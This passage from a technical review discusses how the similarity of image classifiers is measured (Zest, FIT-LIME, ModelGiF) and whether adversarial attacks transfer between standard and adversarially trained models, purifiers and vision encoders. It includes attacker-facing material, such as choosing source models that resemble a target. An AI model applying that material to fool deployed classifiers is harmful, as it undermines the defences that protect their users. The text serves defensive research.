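Suppose we compare two models on two reference images with two patches each. On the first image, both models have coefficients $(4,0)$. On the second, one has $(0,1)$ and the other $(1,0)$. The cosines for the two images average 0.5, but the full signatures $(4,0,0,1)$ and $(4,0,1,0)$ have a cosine of $16/17\approx0.94$. Images on which masking strongly affects the output dominate the distance, and a complete disagreement on another image may barely change it.

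### How small a distance is suspicious?

A distance of 0.14 is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart unrelated models are. The team's code, published as *Zest Model Distance*, includes instructions for measuring this. Suppose an owner suspects that someone made a ResNet20 by copying their ResNet50. The owner trains pairs of unrelated models, each with one ResNet20 and one ResNet50, and averages the distances within the pairs to get a reference distance. The team recommends using at least five pairs. It treats the suspect and the original as related if the distance between them, divided by the reference distance, is below 1. When both models have the same architecture and training settings, the reference distance is a retraining baseline.

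This threshold is too lenient if applied literally, because unrelated pairs vary around their average and about half of them could fall below it. A stricter rule would be to accuse someone only if the suspect model is closer to the original than the models in every reference pair are to each other. If the suspect is unrelated, it and the original form one more reference pair, and the probability that this pair is the closest of the $n+1$ pairs is $1/(n+1)$. That is 17% with five reference pairs and 5% with 19.

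The owner can compute a signature from queries alone, but setting the threshold also requires them to know or guess the suspect's architecture so they can train suitable reference models.

### Detecting copied models

In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested Zest on copies of four image classifiers: a MobileNetV2 and a ResNet18 trained on photographs of flowers, and another of each trained on photographs of dogs. Zest recognised all 4 unchanged copies, all 12 fine-tuned copies and 11 of 12 pruned copies, which had less important parts removed. But it recognised only 2 of 8 extracted models, which are trained to imitate the original's outputs without access to its weights.

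Zest also wrongly flagged 11 of 144 comparisons with independent models (7.6%). Only 48 of the 144 involved a model derived from a classifier trained on the same photographs as the original, and these should be the hardest to tell from copies. If all 11 false alarms came from this group, the false alarm rate for models that do the same job would be 23%.

*Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) compared Zest with other detection methods, allowing each 100 queries and a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. The table shows the share of copies detected by Zest and by a simple baseline that uses no explanations.

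| How the copy was made | Zest | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 100% | 100% |
| Weights stored at lower precision | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 100% |
| Adaptation to another task | 78% | 100% |
| Pruning | 86% | 91% |
| Extraction from probabilities | 74% | 78% |
| Extraction from labels | 38% | 46% |
| Extraction from labels, with adversarial training | 29% | 92% |

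The limit of 100 queries puts Zest at a disadvantage, since Godinot and colleagues say it needs between 1,000 and 128,000 queries to perform as advertised. More queries may not solve Zest's problem with detecting extracted models, though, because Shao and colleagues describe no such limit and Zest still missed most of them.

One likely reason is that an extracted model is trained to match the original's outputs on ordinary images, while Zest uses outputs on images with patches missing, where the two models need not agree. Probabilities give the copy more information than labels do, which is consistent with the higher detection rate for models extracted from probabilities.

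This gap matters for security because attackers also use extraction to make source models. A model at a large Zest distance from the target could therefore still have been built to imitate the target and be used to attack it.

The baseline in the table is the Anna Karenina heuristic, named after Tolstoy's remark that each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. The owner collects inputs that the original misclassifies and checks whether the suspect gives the same wrong answers. An unchanged copy always does. To see why an unrelated model often doesn't, let $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ be the accuracies of the original and the suspect, and let $\delta$ be the share of all inputs on which they disagree. If they disagree on an input that the original gets right, the suspect must be wrong, which happens on at most $1-\alpha'$ of inputs. The other disagreements must fall on the original's mistakes,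 so

$$P(\text{disagree}\mid\text{original is wrong})\ \ge\ \frac{\delta-(1-\alpha')}{1-\alpha}.$$

For example, suppose the original model is 90% accurate, the suspect is 95% accurate, and they disagree on 12% of all inputs. They must then disagree on at least $(0.12-0.05)/0.10=70\%$ of the inputs the original misclassifies.

Explanations thus gave no advantage over counting shared mistakes in this comparison. Godinot and colleagues also criticise the benchmarks, because almost any method detects most of the copies in them. The perfect scores in the first rows are weak evidence of how Zest would do against a thief who tries to avoid detection, perhaps by training the copy to behave differently on masked images.

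### False accusations and a targeted signature

The owner may also be dishonest. Shao and colleagues showed that an owner can choose unusually easy images as the reference set, so that independent models respond to them similarly. This reduced the Zest distance between independent models from 0.177 to 0.114 on dogs and from 0.161 to 0.098 on flowers. Genuine copies and other reused models had average distances of 0.095 and 0.072.

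Shao and colleagues conclude that an independent developer would be falsely accused. With Zest, this depends on the threshold. The independent models were still 20% and 36% further away than the average reused model, but a threshold high enough to catch reused models with above-average distances could also catch these independent models.

Their alternative, FIT-LIME, fixes the explanation in advance. The owner registers a small black-and-white picture, such as a logo of 16 by 16 squares, and slightly alters some images until the signs of the LIME coefficients on the original model reproduce it. A verifier then computes the coefficients on the suspect and counts how many of the 256 signs are wrong. If an unrelated model's signs were independent coin flips, the probability of at most $m$ errors would be

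$$\frac{1}{2^{256}}\sum_{d=0}^{m}\binom{256}{d}.$$

For $m=80$, the team's threshold, this is about one in a billion. Unrelated models did get about half the signs wrong on average, as coin flips would. But the signs of neighbouring squares may depend on each other, so the real risk of a false alarm could be higher.

FIT-LIME recognised every reused model, including the extracted ones, and produced no false alarms in 144 comparisons with independent models. It had an advantage over Zest because the owner makes some modified copies beforehand and takes them into account when altering the images. FIT-LIME also worked when the suspect model returned only labels, so hiding the scores may not prevent this kind of comparison, although the team left models adapted to another task out of that test. Severi and colleagues had assumed that LIME could not be applied to label-only models.

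FIT-LIME is less useful for predicting shared weaknesses. The owner tunes the images to one model and its copies, so a high error count shows only that the suspect model probably isn't a copy. Two independent models can both get half the signs wrong and still be vulnerable to the same attack.

### Gradients instead of masked patches

An owner with access to the suspect's gradients can do better than Zest. Song, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *ModelGiF*, use the gradients along the straight line from a black image $x_0$ to each reference image $x_k$, much as Integrated Gradients does. Instead of keeping only the final total, they record the running total at every point $t$ of the path:

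$$g_k(t)=\int_0^t\nabla f\big(x_0+a(x_k-x_0)\big)\,da.$$

The distance between two models is the sum of $1-\cos$ between their running totals, taken over all points and all reference images. In tests on two sets of photographs, this distance perfectly separated stolen models from unrelated ones for every type of theft, including extraction with adversarial training. Shao and colleagues also found no errors when they tested it. But computing the distance requires gradients, which a suspected thief is unlikely to provide voluntarily.

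Song and colleagues also tested whether explanation distances reflect looser relationships between models. They took 17 networks trained for different visual tasks, such as finding edges or estimating depth, and compared the distances with how well each network served as a starting point for the other tasks. The rank correlation with this measure was 0.36 for Zest, 0.62 for plain gradients and about 0.83 for ModelGiF. The test used only the part of each network that encodes the image, while Zest was designed for complete classifiers. The result still suggests that a distance can work well for detecting close copies but poorly for ranking more distant models.

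### Checking whether a model has forgotten data

Jia and colleagues also applied Zest to machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of certain training examples from a finished model, for instance after a privacy request. Song and colleagues repeated the design with ModelGiF, using 128 randomly chosen training images as both the data to forget and the reference images. They compared the original model with three others:

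- a model trained on the same data from a different random start
- a model retrained from scratch without the 128 images
- the original model after further training meant to make it forget them

The model retrained without the images was further from the original than the one that had seen them. The distance could thus detect the absence of 128 images, a tiny part of the training data. The model produced by further training was closer to the original than either of the others, although its distance grew as training continued. Song and colleagues conclude that this model hadn't thoroughly forgotten the images.

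The distance alone doesn't support that conclusion. Further training starts from the original's weights, so the new model would resemble the original in many ways even if it had lost every trace of the 128 images. A fairer comparison would use a model that never saw the images but shares as much training history with the original as the new model does.

*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* uses Zest where the baseline is easier to obtain. Several servers run the same training for a customer, and the distances between the resulting models help expose a server that secretly trained its model on an extra task.

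### Does a small distance predict transfer?

Severi and colleagues asked whether an attack is more likely to transfer when the source model has a small Zest distance to the target. The theory doesn't guarantee this, because transfer depends on how a model responds to small changes in a particular direction, whereas LIME measures how it responds when whole patches of the image are removed. The two responses could be related, since both depend on which parts of the image a model uses, but only an experiment can show how closely.

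They used 13 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. The models came from six families: DenseNet, ResNet, VGG, MobileNet, GoogLeNet and Inception. All 13 classified the same 100 test images correctly, and the team attacked these images on each model with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1. Then they recorded how many of the altered images each of the other models misclassified.

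For each target, the table gives the Pearson correlation between a source's cosine distance to the target and its attacks' transfer rate. A correlation near −1 means that attacks from closer sources consistently transferred better.

| Target | 128 reference images | 32 reference images |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | −0.871 | −0.868 |
| DenseNet-121 | −0.830 | −0.793 |
| DenseNet-169 | −0.814 | −0.767 |
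| ResNet-18 | −0.765 | −0.789 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.743 | −0.677 |
| ResNet-34 | −0.734 | −0.709 |
| VGG-19 | −0.725 | −0.764 |
| VGG-16 | −0.724 | −0.757 |
| Inception-v3 | −0.632 | −0.533 |
| GoogLeNet | −0.440 | −0.446 |
| VGG-13 | −0.355 | −0.368 |
| MobileNetV2 | −0.111 | −0.176 |
| VGG-11 | 0.026 | −0.031 |
| Average | −0.594 | −0.591 |

Severi and colleagues present DenseNet-161 first and in most detail. They chose it at random, but it had the strongest correlation of all 13. Distance accounts for 76% of the variation in transfer rates for DenseNet-161 and about 1% for MobileNetV2. The median correlation of −0.725 is a better guide to a typical target in this collection than either the best case or the average, but someone facing a new target doesn't know whether it will behave like a DenseNet or like MobileNetV2.

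Each correlation is computed from only 12 source models. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval is −0.96 to −0.59 for DenseNet-161 and −0.64 to 0.49 for MobileNetV2. The relationship for DenseNet-161 is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, while the MobileNetV2 data are consistent with anything from a fairly strong negative relationship to a moderate positive one. The intervals are probably still too narrow, because several of the 12 sources are closely related. The 13 rows are also not independent confirmations, because they reuse the same models.

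The correlation also depends on the choice of distance. With 128 reference images, it averaged −0.439 under the $L_\infty$ norm, which keeps only the largest difference between corresponding coefficients, so a single unusual patch can determine the distance. For ResNet-50, the $L_\infty$ correlation went from −0.483 with 128 images to 0.053 with 32, while the cosine results barely changed. For MobileNetV2, however, $L_\infty$ did better than cosine, with a correlation of −0.527.

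### Why the correlation disappears for some targets

Attacks from all the other models, including VGG-11's closest relatives, transferred very poorly to VGG-11, which leaves little variation between sources for the distance to predict. With 100 images and a true transfer rate of 10%, the measured rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so chance could easily hide small differences between sources.

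VGG-11 was not robust in general, since Severi and colleagues' direct attacks on it with the same budget succeeded more than 90% of the time. Fooling it may take somewhat larger changes to the input than fooling the other models, as with the strongly regularised SVM in the digits experiment, or its gradients may point in different directions from the other models' gradients. Zest doesn't measure how far inputs are from a target's decision boundary, and masking patches may miss differences in gradients.

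Leaving out VGG-11's row only changes the average correlation from −0.594 to −0.645, although Severi and colleagues say that VGG-11 weakens the average considerably. MobileNetV2, VGG-13 and GoogLeNet also have weak correlations, which poor transfer to VGG-11 doesn't explain.

The choice of source model can also distort the results. VGG-19 was the only model on which the direct attack succeeded less than 90% of the time, and it was also the furthest, or tied for the furthest, from each of the nine models outside its family. Poor transfer from VGG-19 would make these correlations more negative, even if the cause were a weak attack rather than a lack of similarity. With only 12 sources, one such model could noticeably change the correlations, and the study doesn't report them without VGG-19.

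The distances also largely follow architecture. Ten of the models had at least one other model from the same family in the collection, and for nine of them the closest model by cosine distance was from that family. The exception was ResNet-50, which was closest to DenseNet-169. Someone who knew only the model families might therefore have predicted much of this pattern.

Severi and colleagues included one target whose architecture they didn't know, a CIFAR-10 classifier built with a commercial service's automated tools. Closer sources again tended to give better attacks, with both 128 and 32 reference images. This is evidence that the relationship extends beyond the 13 downloaded models, but it comes from one service, and the study gives no correlation coefficient for it.

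### Who benefits from the distance

An attacker can use this distance to choose a source model that resembles the target, and a defender can use it to choose models that differ from each other, so that one attack is less likely to fool them all. Severi and colleagues emphasise the attacker's use, because the attacker needs only one set of queries to compute the target's signature, while attacks that query the target directly need new queries for every input.

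For either purpose, the distance has to pick out the right model, and a correlation over all 12 sources shows only partly whether it does. The correlation can be high simply because DenseNets and VGGs are far apart. The order of the closest candidates is less certain. With 128 reference images, DenseNet-161 and DenseNet-169 were both 0.141 from DenseNet-121, but with 32 images, DenseNet-161 was at 0.160 and DenseNet-169 at 0.132. The study doesn't report how often the closest source also gave the most successful attacks.

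Errors in predicting transfer harm the defender more than the attacker. An attacker benefits from a source model that works better on average, and can try another if it fails. A defender who relies on two dissimilar models needs attacks not to transfer between those two, and the distance gives almost no assurance of that for a target like MobileNetV2.

A defender who owns both models can do better by attacking each one and counting how many of the attacks fool the other. Zest is more useful to a customer who is choosing between two suppliers' detectors and can only send queries. A small distance would give the customer reason to suspect that the second detector adds little protection, but if the distance were large, the customer would still need to test with real attacks.

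## Adversarially trained classifiers: similar sensitivity, shared weakness

Adversarial training, the usual way to make an image classifier robust, also changes which pixels the classifier responds to. These changes seem to be similar across models of different designs, so the same attack might fool several robust models, even though each is hard to fool on its own.

Two recent studies draw this conclusion, one from accuracy under attack and the other from a new kind of explanation map. Their data show that robust classifiers share more weaknesses with each other than with standard ones (those without adversarial training). But when the attacker is allowed to change the image only slightly, most attacks on one robust classifier still fail against another.

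### Why adversarial training changes the gradient

Ordinary training lowers the loss on the images as they are. Adversarial training lowers it on the worst version of each image within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)\Big].$$

For a small budget, the attacker does best by moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient entry, which gives

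$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)\approx\ell(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_1.$$

Adversarial training therefore works roughly like ordinary training with a penalty on the sum of the absolute gradient values. This penalty tends to push small gradient entries to zero, as with the linear SVMs described earlier.

Suppose a linear model must give a score of 1 to an image with one strong feature of value 1 and a hundred weak features of value 0.1. The shortest weight vector that does this puts 0.5 on the strong feature and 0.05 on each weak one. Its absolute weights sum to 5.5, so an $L_\infty$ attack with a budget of 0.1 lowers the score by 0.55. A model that uses only the strong feature has weights that sum to 1, so the same attack lowers its score by only 0.1. Under an $L_2$ attack with the same budget, the first model loses 0.07 and the second loses 0.1. Of the two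 attacks, only the $L_\infty$ attack favors a model that drops the weak features.

In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. As the data and the network grow and the budget shrinks at a suitable rate, training selects from the most accurate classifiers one that minimises the sum of the average $\|\nabla f(x)\|_1$ and a measure of complexity. The theorem covers a close variant of adversarial training rather than the usual objective, and doesn't extend to deep networks.

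Their experiments do use deep networks. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, training with larger $L_\infty$ budgets gave sparser gradients. Even small budgets, which barely affected accuracy, visibly increased sparsity. $L_2$ training did not. One of their measures counts gradient entries below a fixed threshold, which can mislead because adversarial training also shrinks the whole gradient. But Hoyer sparsity, which doesn't depend on the gradient's scale, showed the same trend.

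*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) had already reported that the gradients of adversarially trained networks line up with features that people notice, such as edges, while those of standard networks look much less meaningful. The evidence that relevance moves onto the object comes largely from looking at examples. Sparsity alone doesn't show this, since a few relevant pixels could lie anywhere.

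Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated two kinds of explanation were. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the coefficient from 0.49 to 0.68 for plain Gradient and from 0.61 to 0.71 for Integrated Gradients. On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, the coefficient for plain Gradient rose only from 0.51 to 0.53, but the training budget was about a twenty-fifth of that for CIFAR-10.

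The explanations also changed less when Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the image. However, the ratio of this change to the change in the model's output was higher in all six comparisons. The higher ratio is hard to interpret because a robust model's output changes less under noise, which raises the ratio even if the explanation is no less stable.

All this evidence comes from images. In other kinds of data, robust features need not match patterns that people recognise, and adversarial training can make explanations less faithful, according to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025). The results below therefore provide little evidence about malware detectors.

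### Robust models as sources of attacks

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) applied adversarial training to 36 image classifier architectures and compared them with standard versions. For the transfer test, they used standard and adversarially trained versions of four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, for a total of 8 source models and 16 target models. They computed attacks on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with changes limited to 16/255 of the brightness range, and recorded how many of the altered images each target still classified correctly.

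The study's accuracies aren't corrected for images that the target misclassified before the attack, and robust targets make more of these mistakes. The table adds the average accuracy on unaltered images, calculated from the study's appendix, and the share of that accuracy that the attack removed.

| Source | Target | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
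| Robust | Robust | 64.3% | 13.16% | 80% |
| Robust | Standard | 78.3% | 26.58% | 66% |
| Standard | Robust | 64.3% | 48.09% | 25% |
| Standard | Standard | 78.3% | 32.88% | 58% |

The main result still holds after the correction, since robust targets withstand attacks from standard sources fairly well and attacks from robust sources very badly. But the correction weakens the claim that robust sources harm robust targets more than they harm standard ones, because they lower accuracy by about the same amount in both cases (51 and 52 percentage points).

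The budget is a bigger problem. Awad and colleagues trained their robust models with a budget of 2/255 and then attacked them with 16/255, eight times as much. Direct attacks at only 5/255 had already reduced the 36 robust models to accuracies between 3% and 13%, so at 16/255 they probably had almost no resistance left. The experiment shows how far attacks transfer between mildly robust models when the attack budget is well above the training budget.

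To explain the result, Awad and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients for a few images. For a photograph of an ostrich, the method assigned relevance to the head, body and legs with the robust DenseNet-121, and to feather texture and patches of background with the standard one. They conclude that robust models rely on the same meaningful parts of the object and so share a weakness. This is plausible, but they don't score how similar the models' explanations are or check whether pairs of models with more similar explanations have higher transfer rates.

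Their attack also follows Integrated Gradients at every step, so the explanation and the attack aren't independent. They attribute the attack's success across architectures to implementation invariance, but that property applies only to networks that compute the same function, and these networks compute different functions.

### Smoother gradients as another explanation

Attacks built on robust models could also transfer well because these models' gradients are steadier. Jiang and Chen's measurements, described earlier, showed that a robust model's gradient hardly changes between an image and its close neighbours. An attack on such a model can keep moving in one direction, while an attack on a standard model follows changes in gradient direction that other models don't share.

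In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) studied both factors to explain a known finding that adversarial training with a small budget makes a model a better source, but training with a large budget makes it a worse one. They argue that more adversarial training makes the source smoother but its gradients less similar to those of standard targets, and that at small budgets the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity.

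For two architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the models' gradients was 0.141 with standard training and only slightly higher, 0.178, when both models were robust. Attacks crafted on a standard model fooled a mildly robust target on 51% of images, and attacks crafted on a robust model fooled it on 77%. But the rate reached 89% when the attacks were crafted on a model that Zhang and colleagues had trained for smoothness, without any attacked images. Shared robust features therefore can't fully explain why attacks transfer, because a model without adversarial training produced attacks that transferred better.

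How much each factor matters depends on the perturbation budget. For a ResNet-50 target on CIFAR-10, raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 lowered the correlation between gradient similarity and attack success from 0.91 to 0.76, while the correlation between smoothness and attack success rose from 0.54 to 0.75. The pattern was less clear on ImageNette. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that a test at 16/255, like Awad and colleagues', is a poor way to tell whether two models are sensitive to the same things.

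*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025), a larger study, tested nine attacks on 181 models with smaller budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. It compared defended models from a public collection with undefended ones. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the targets lost on average, excluding errors they made without an attack. The defended source is the one with median robustness.

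| Source | Target | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended | Defended | 9.0 | 4.2 |
| Undefended | Defended | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Defended | Undefended | 20.9 | 8.2 |
| Undefended | Undefended | 71.4 | 33.2 |

This result only partly agrees with Awad and colleagues' *Defense That Attacks*. In both studies, defended sources were better against defended targets. Against undefended targets, they were much worse here but better in *Defense That Attacks*. The difference in budgets may explain the disagreement, and so may Awad and colleagues' use of only mild adversarial training, which Zhang and colleagues found to improve a source.

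Fenaux and colleagues emphasise that attacks on defended models are several times more effective when the source model is also defended, but on ImageNet the average gain is 2.5 points. They also found that, among defended source models, greater robustness didn't reliably make attacks transfer better.

### Rules for measuring transfer

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that common tests exaggerate how similar models are. They use three main rules.

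A small perturbation budget is a better test of shared weakness, because a large change can damage an image's content so much that many models fail whether or not they share a weakness. With a standard ResNet-50 as the source, the strongest attack tested, OPS, fooled three other standard models on 71.9% of images at a budget of 16/255 but only 14.3% at 4/255. The main test therefore uses 4/255.

Researchers disagree on how large a perturbation to allow. The benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) still uses 16/255 and calls it common practice, while *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) describes a rapid move to 8/255 and even 4/255.

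But the size of the change can't fully explain the high transfer at 16/255. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a basic attack that repeatedly follows the sign of the source's gradient, fooled the other models on only 6.2% of images with the same budget and source. Wang and colleagues also checked this with targeted attacks, which have to produce one particular wrong label. General damage to the image rarely does that.

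Counting only images that every model classifies correctly before the attack excludes ordinary mistakes. Zhang and colleagues apply a similar rule to each pair of models and also require the attack to fool the source model. However, images that all eight models get right are probably easier than average, so the measured rates may be too low for typical images.

An attack may fail against a robust target simply because the target is hard to fool. The normalised rate is therefore the transfer rate divided by the success rate of a direct attack on the target, much like the ratio Demontis and colleagues used for digits and malware.

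If a transferred attack fools a target on 8% of images and a direct attack fools it on 40%, dividing the first rate by the second gives 20%. This ratio is useful for judging whether two models share their remaining weaknesses, but it doesn't measure the transferred attack's risk to someone using the target, which is still 8%.

### Three-valued sensitivity maps

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether robust models that fall to the same attacks are also sensitive at the same pixels. For each colour value $i$ of each pixel, they reduce the loss gradient $g_i$ to one of three values:

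$$m_i=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } |g_i|\le\tau,\\ +1 & \text{if } g_i>\tau,\\ -1 & \text{if } g_i<-\tau.\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\tau$ is $10^{-5}$. The similarity of two models is the cosine between their maps, averaged over 100 images. For maps with $n_1$ and $n_2$ non-zero values, this equals

$$\frac{(\text{places with the same sign})-(\text{places with opposite signs})}{\sqrt{n_1n_2}}.$$

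Suppose two models have the gradients $(50,-4,0.3,2,-0.5)$ and $(3,-40,2,0.4,0.2)$, in units of $\tau$. Their maps are $(1,-1,0,1,0)$ and $(1,-1,1,0,0)$, which share two signs and have no opposite signs, so their similarity is $2/3$. The cosine of the gradients is only 0.15, because their largest entries are in different places. To first order, an $L_\infty$ attack computed on the first model would have 99% of the effect on the second that an attack computed on the second would have. Map similarity is therefore better suited to $L_\infty$ attacks than the cosine, although it ignores how strongly the target responds to each pixel.

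The fixed threshold complicates comparisons between robust and standard models. Robust models have much smaller gradients, so the threshold sets more of their values to zero. If it keeps a tenth of a robust model's values and all of a standard model's, their similarity can't exceed $\sqrt{0.1}\approx0.32$, even if every remaining sign agrees. Keeping the same share of values for each model would avoid this problem.

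### Eight classifiers

The main experiment used four architectures (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B), each in a standard and a robust version. Map similarity was positive for every pair of robust models and near zero for every other pair. Normalised transfer followed the same pattern.

Attacks rarely transferred between the standard and robust ResNet-50s, even though the two share an architecture. With a budget of 4/255, PGD attacks crafted on the standard model fooled the robust one on 0.4% of images, and those crafted on the robust model fooled the standard one on 5.6%. Direct attacks fooled the standard model on every image and the robust model on 32.2%. None of the six other attacks tested had a transfer rate above 2.2% from standard to robust or 6.4% from robust to standard.

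Transfer between robust models of different architectures is higher than 0.4%, but still low. The table gives the share of images on which a PGD attack succeeded, with direct attacks on the diagonal.

| Robust source | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | 14.2% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| ViT-B | 7.4% | 1.6% | 42.0% | 5.4% |
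| Swin-B | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 32.4% |

On average, transferred attacks fooled a robust target on 5.8% of images. Dividing each rate by the rate at which direct attacks fool the target gives 10% to 32%, with an average of 18%. PGD attacks on the standard ResNet-50 fooled the three other standard models on 2.8% of images. If direct attacks fool those models nearly every time, as they do the standard ResNet-50, their normalised transfer rate is about 3%. Robust models then look about six times as vulnerable to attacks transferred from each other as standard models do, but only twice as vulnerable before normalisation.

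Normalisation also makes weak attacks look more transferable. Against robust models, OPS transferred on 5.9% of images, almost the same as PGD, but it was worse as a direct attack, succeeding on 4.4% to 17.4% of images. Dividing by these smaller numbers gives an average of 48% instead of 18%, although the attacker fools no more images. Reports of a normalised rate should therefore use the strongest available direct attack as the denominator and also give the absolute rate.

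At a perturbation budget of 16/255, PGD attacks transferred between robust models on 37.2% of images, or 43% after normalisation. Both rates depend heavily on the budget, so the study's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", is too strong for these classifiers at 4/255.

### Does map similarity explain the transfer?

Wang and colleagues take the matching patterns as evidence that aligned sensitivity causes the transfer. Four robust models make only six pairs, and the comparison is mostly between robust and standard models. Any property that robust models share and standard models lack, such as smoothness, would produce the same pattern. A better test would check whether the more similar robust pairs also have higher transfer.

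The transfer rates also vary in ways that map similarity can't explain. Attacks on Swin-B fool ViT-B on 13.6% of images, but attacks on ViT-B fool Swin-B on only 5.4%, although the similarity is the same in both directions. Attacks on every other model transfer poorly to ConvNeXt-B, which is also the hardest to attack directly. The highest rate in the table is between two models whose robust versions come from the same training study, so a shared training recipe may contribute.

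The maps also aren't independent of the attack. PGD moves each pixel according to the sign of the source's loss gradient, and the map records that sign wherever the gradient is large enough. The finding that similar attacks succeed against models with similar maps therefore mainly confirms, for one kind of budget, the gradient alignment argument described earlier. This makes the maps a reasonable way to predict transfer, but it doesn't explain why adversarial training would align the gradients.

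Similar sensitivity also does not make two models behave alike in general. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) compared models with different amounts of $L_2$ adversarial training in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*. To test whether two models used the same features, they altered an image until one model represented it almost like an image of a different class. This alteration adds mainly the features that the first model uses. They then showed the altered image to the other model.

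More robust models agreed more often on these altered images, so they seem to use more of the same features. On ordinary photographs, however, they agreed less often than standard models did, and differences in accuracy explained only part of the drop. A buyer who sees similar maps for two robust classifiers shouldn't assume that they make the same mistakes on ordinary photographs.

### Purifiers that share a classifier

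A purifier cleans an image before the classifier sees it, for example by blurring it, compressing it, or adding noise and then removing it with a generative model. Wang and colleagues tested eight purifiers, each in front of the same standard ResNet-50. They computed the attacks through this ResNet-50 with a ninth, lightweight purifier, DDIM, in front of it.

With a budget of 4/255, an ordinary attack on the classifier alone fooled the eight protected systems on an average of 16% of images. The attack through DDIM fooled them on an average of 80% (58% to 96% for individual purifiers). The rule about correctly classified images seems not to have been applied with the purifiers in place, because they caused errors on 2% to 13% of the images even without an attack. These errors could account for much of the 16% but only a little of the 80%. General damage to the images probably doesn't explain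 the 80% either, since targeted attacks at 16/255 worked about as well.

This is a serious result for anyone who protects a publicly available classifier with a private purifier. It is weaker evidence that purifiers themselves share a weakness, because the attacker has the gradients of the exact classifier every target uses. Wang and colleagues reply that a shared classifier doesn't guarantee transfer. When they replaced DDIM with a simple averaging filter, attacks fooled four of the five generative purifiers on only 7% to 13% of images.

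That shows the choice of purifier matters, but not how much of the 80% would remain if a different classifier followed the target purifier. It could be far less, because PGD attacks on the standard ResNet-50 rarely fool other standard classifiers at this budget.

The similarity scores for purifiers need particular care, because their maps have a different meaning. Since some purifiers have no usable gradient, Wang and colleagues add random noise to the image and watch each value in the purified output:

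- It gets 0 if it hardly changes.
- It gets −1 if it always shifts in the same direction, whatever the sign of the noise.
- It gets +1 in the remaining cases, which they interpret as still open to attack.

Both 0 and −1 thus mark places where the purifier suppresses or redirects an attack, yet a shared −1 raises the cosine as much as a shared +1. Suppose each of two purifiers leaves a different tenth of the image sensitive and smooths the rest. They agree on 80% of the values and disagree on 20%, so their similarity is 0.6, although they share no sensitive locations. The study's positive scores for all pairs of purifiers therefore can't establish that they share weak points. Comparing only the places marked +1 would be more informative.

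### Visual encoders and the value of switching models

The third experiment used a system that answers questions about images. A visual encoder turns the image into numbers, and a language model uses them to write the answer. Wang and colleagues kept the language model fixed and compared the standard encoder CLIP with three robust ones, FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP.

At 4/255, attacks on CLIP almost never fooled a system with a robust encoder (at most 0.6% of questions). Attacks on one robust encoder fooled systems with a different robust encoder on 6.0% to 11.8% of questions. These rates are close to those for the robust classifiers, but direct attacks succeeded on only about 13% of questions, so normalised transfer is between 43% and 91%. Adversarial training may not be the only cause of this high transfer. The three robust encoders share an architecture and were all fine-tuned from CLIP, so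 they had much more in common from the start than the four robust classifiers did.

The difference matters for a defender who switches randomly between models so that an attacker can't know which one will receive the image. Wang and colleagues warn that shared weaknesses can defeat this defence. Suppose the attacker computes a PGD attack on the robust ViT-B, and the defender picks either that model or the robust Swin-B with equal probability. Switching lowers the attack's average success rate from 42.0% to $(42.0+5.4)/2=23.7\%$. If the attacker targets FARE and the defender switches between FARE and SimCLIP, the rate falls only from 13.8% to 12.7%. An attack computed against both models at once could succeed more often in either case, so a defender should also test that attack before relying on switching.

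## Rival predictors: architecture, pretraining and internal representations

A customer can ask two suppliers which network design they used, which public model they started from and what data they trained on. Someone with full access to both models can also compare their internal activations. If these comparisons predict attack transfer as well as explanation similarity does, computing explanations is unnecessary.

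In the study of LIME-based distances, a model's closest neighbour usually came from its own architecture family, so knowing the family might have been enough to predict whether attacks transfer. Awad and colleagues also note that attacks can transfer strongly between closely related architectures without any adversarial training. But architecture can't fully explain transfer, since Wang and colleagues found that attacks rarely transfer between a standard and a robust ResNet-50.

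### Comparing internal representations

At each layer, a neural network turns an image into a list of activations, its representation of the image. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how closely two networks agree on which images are similar to each other. Comparing their activations entry by entry wouldn't work, because the layers may differ in size and a unit in one network has no fixed counterpart in the other.

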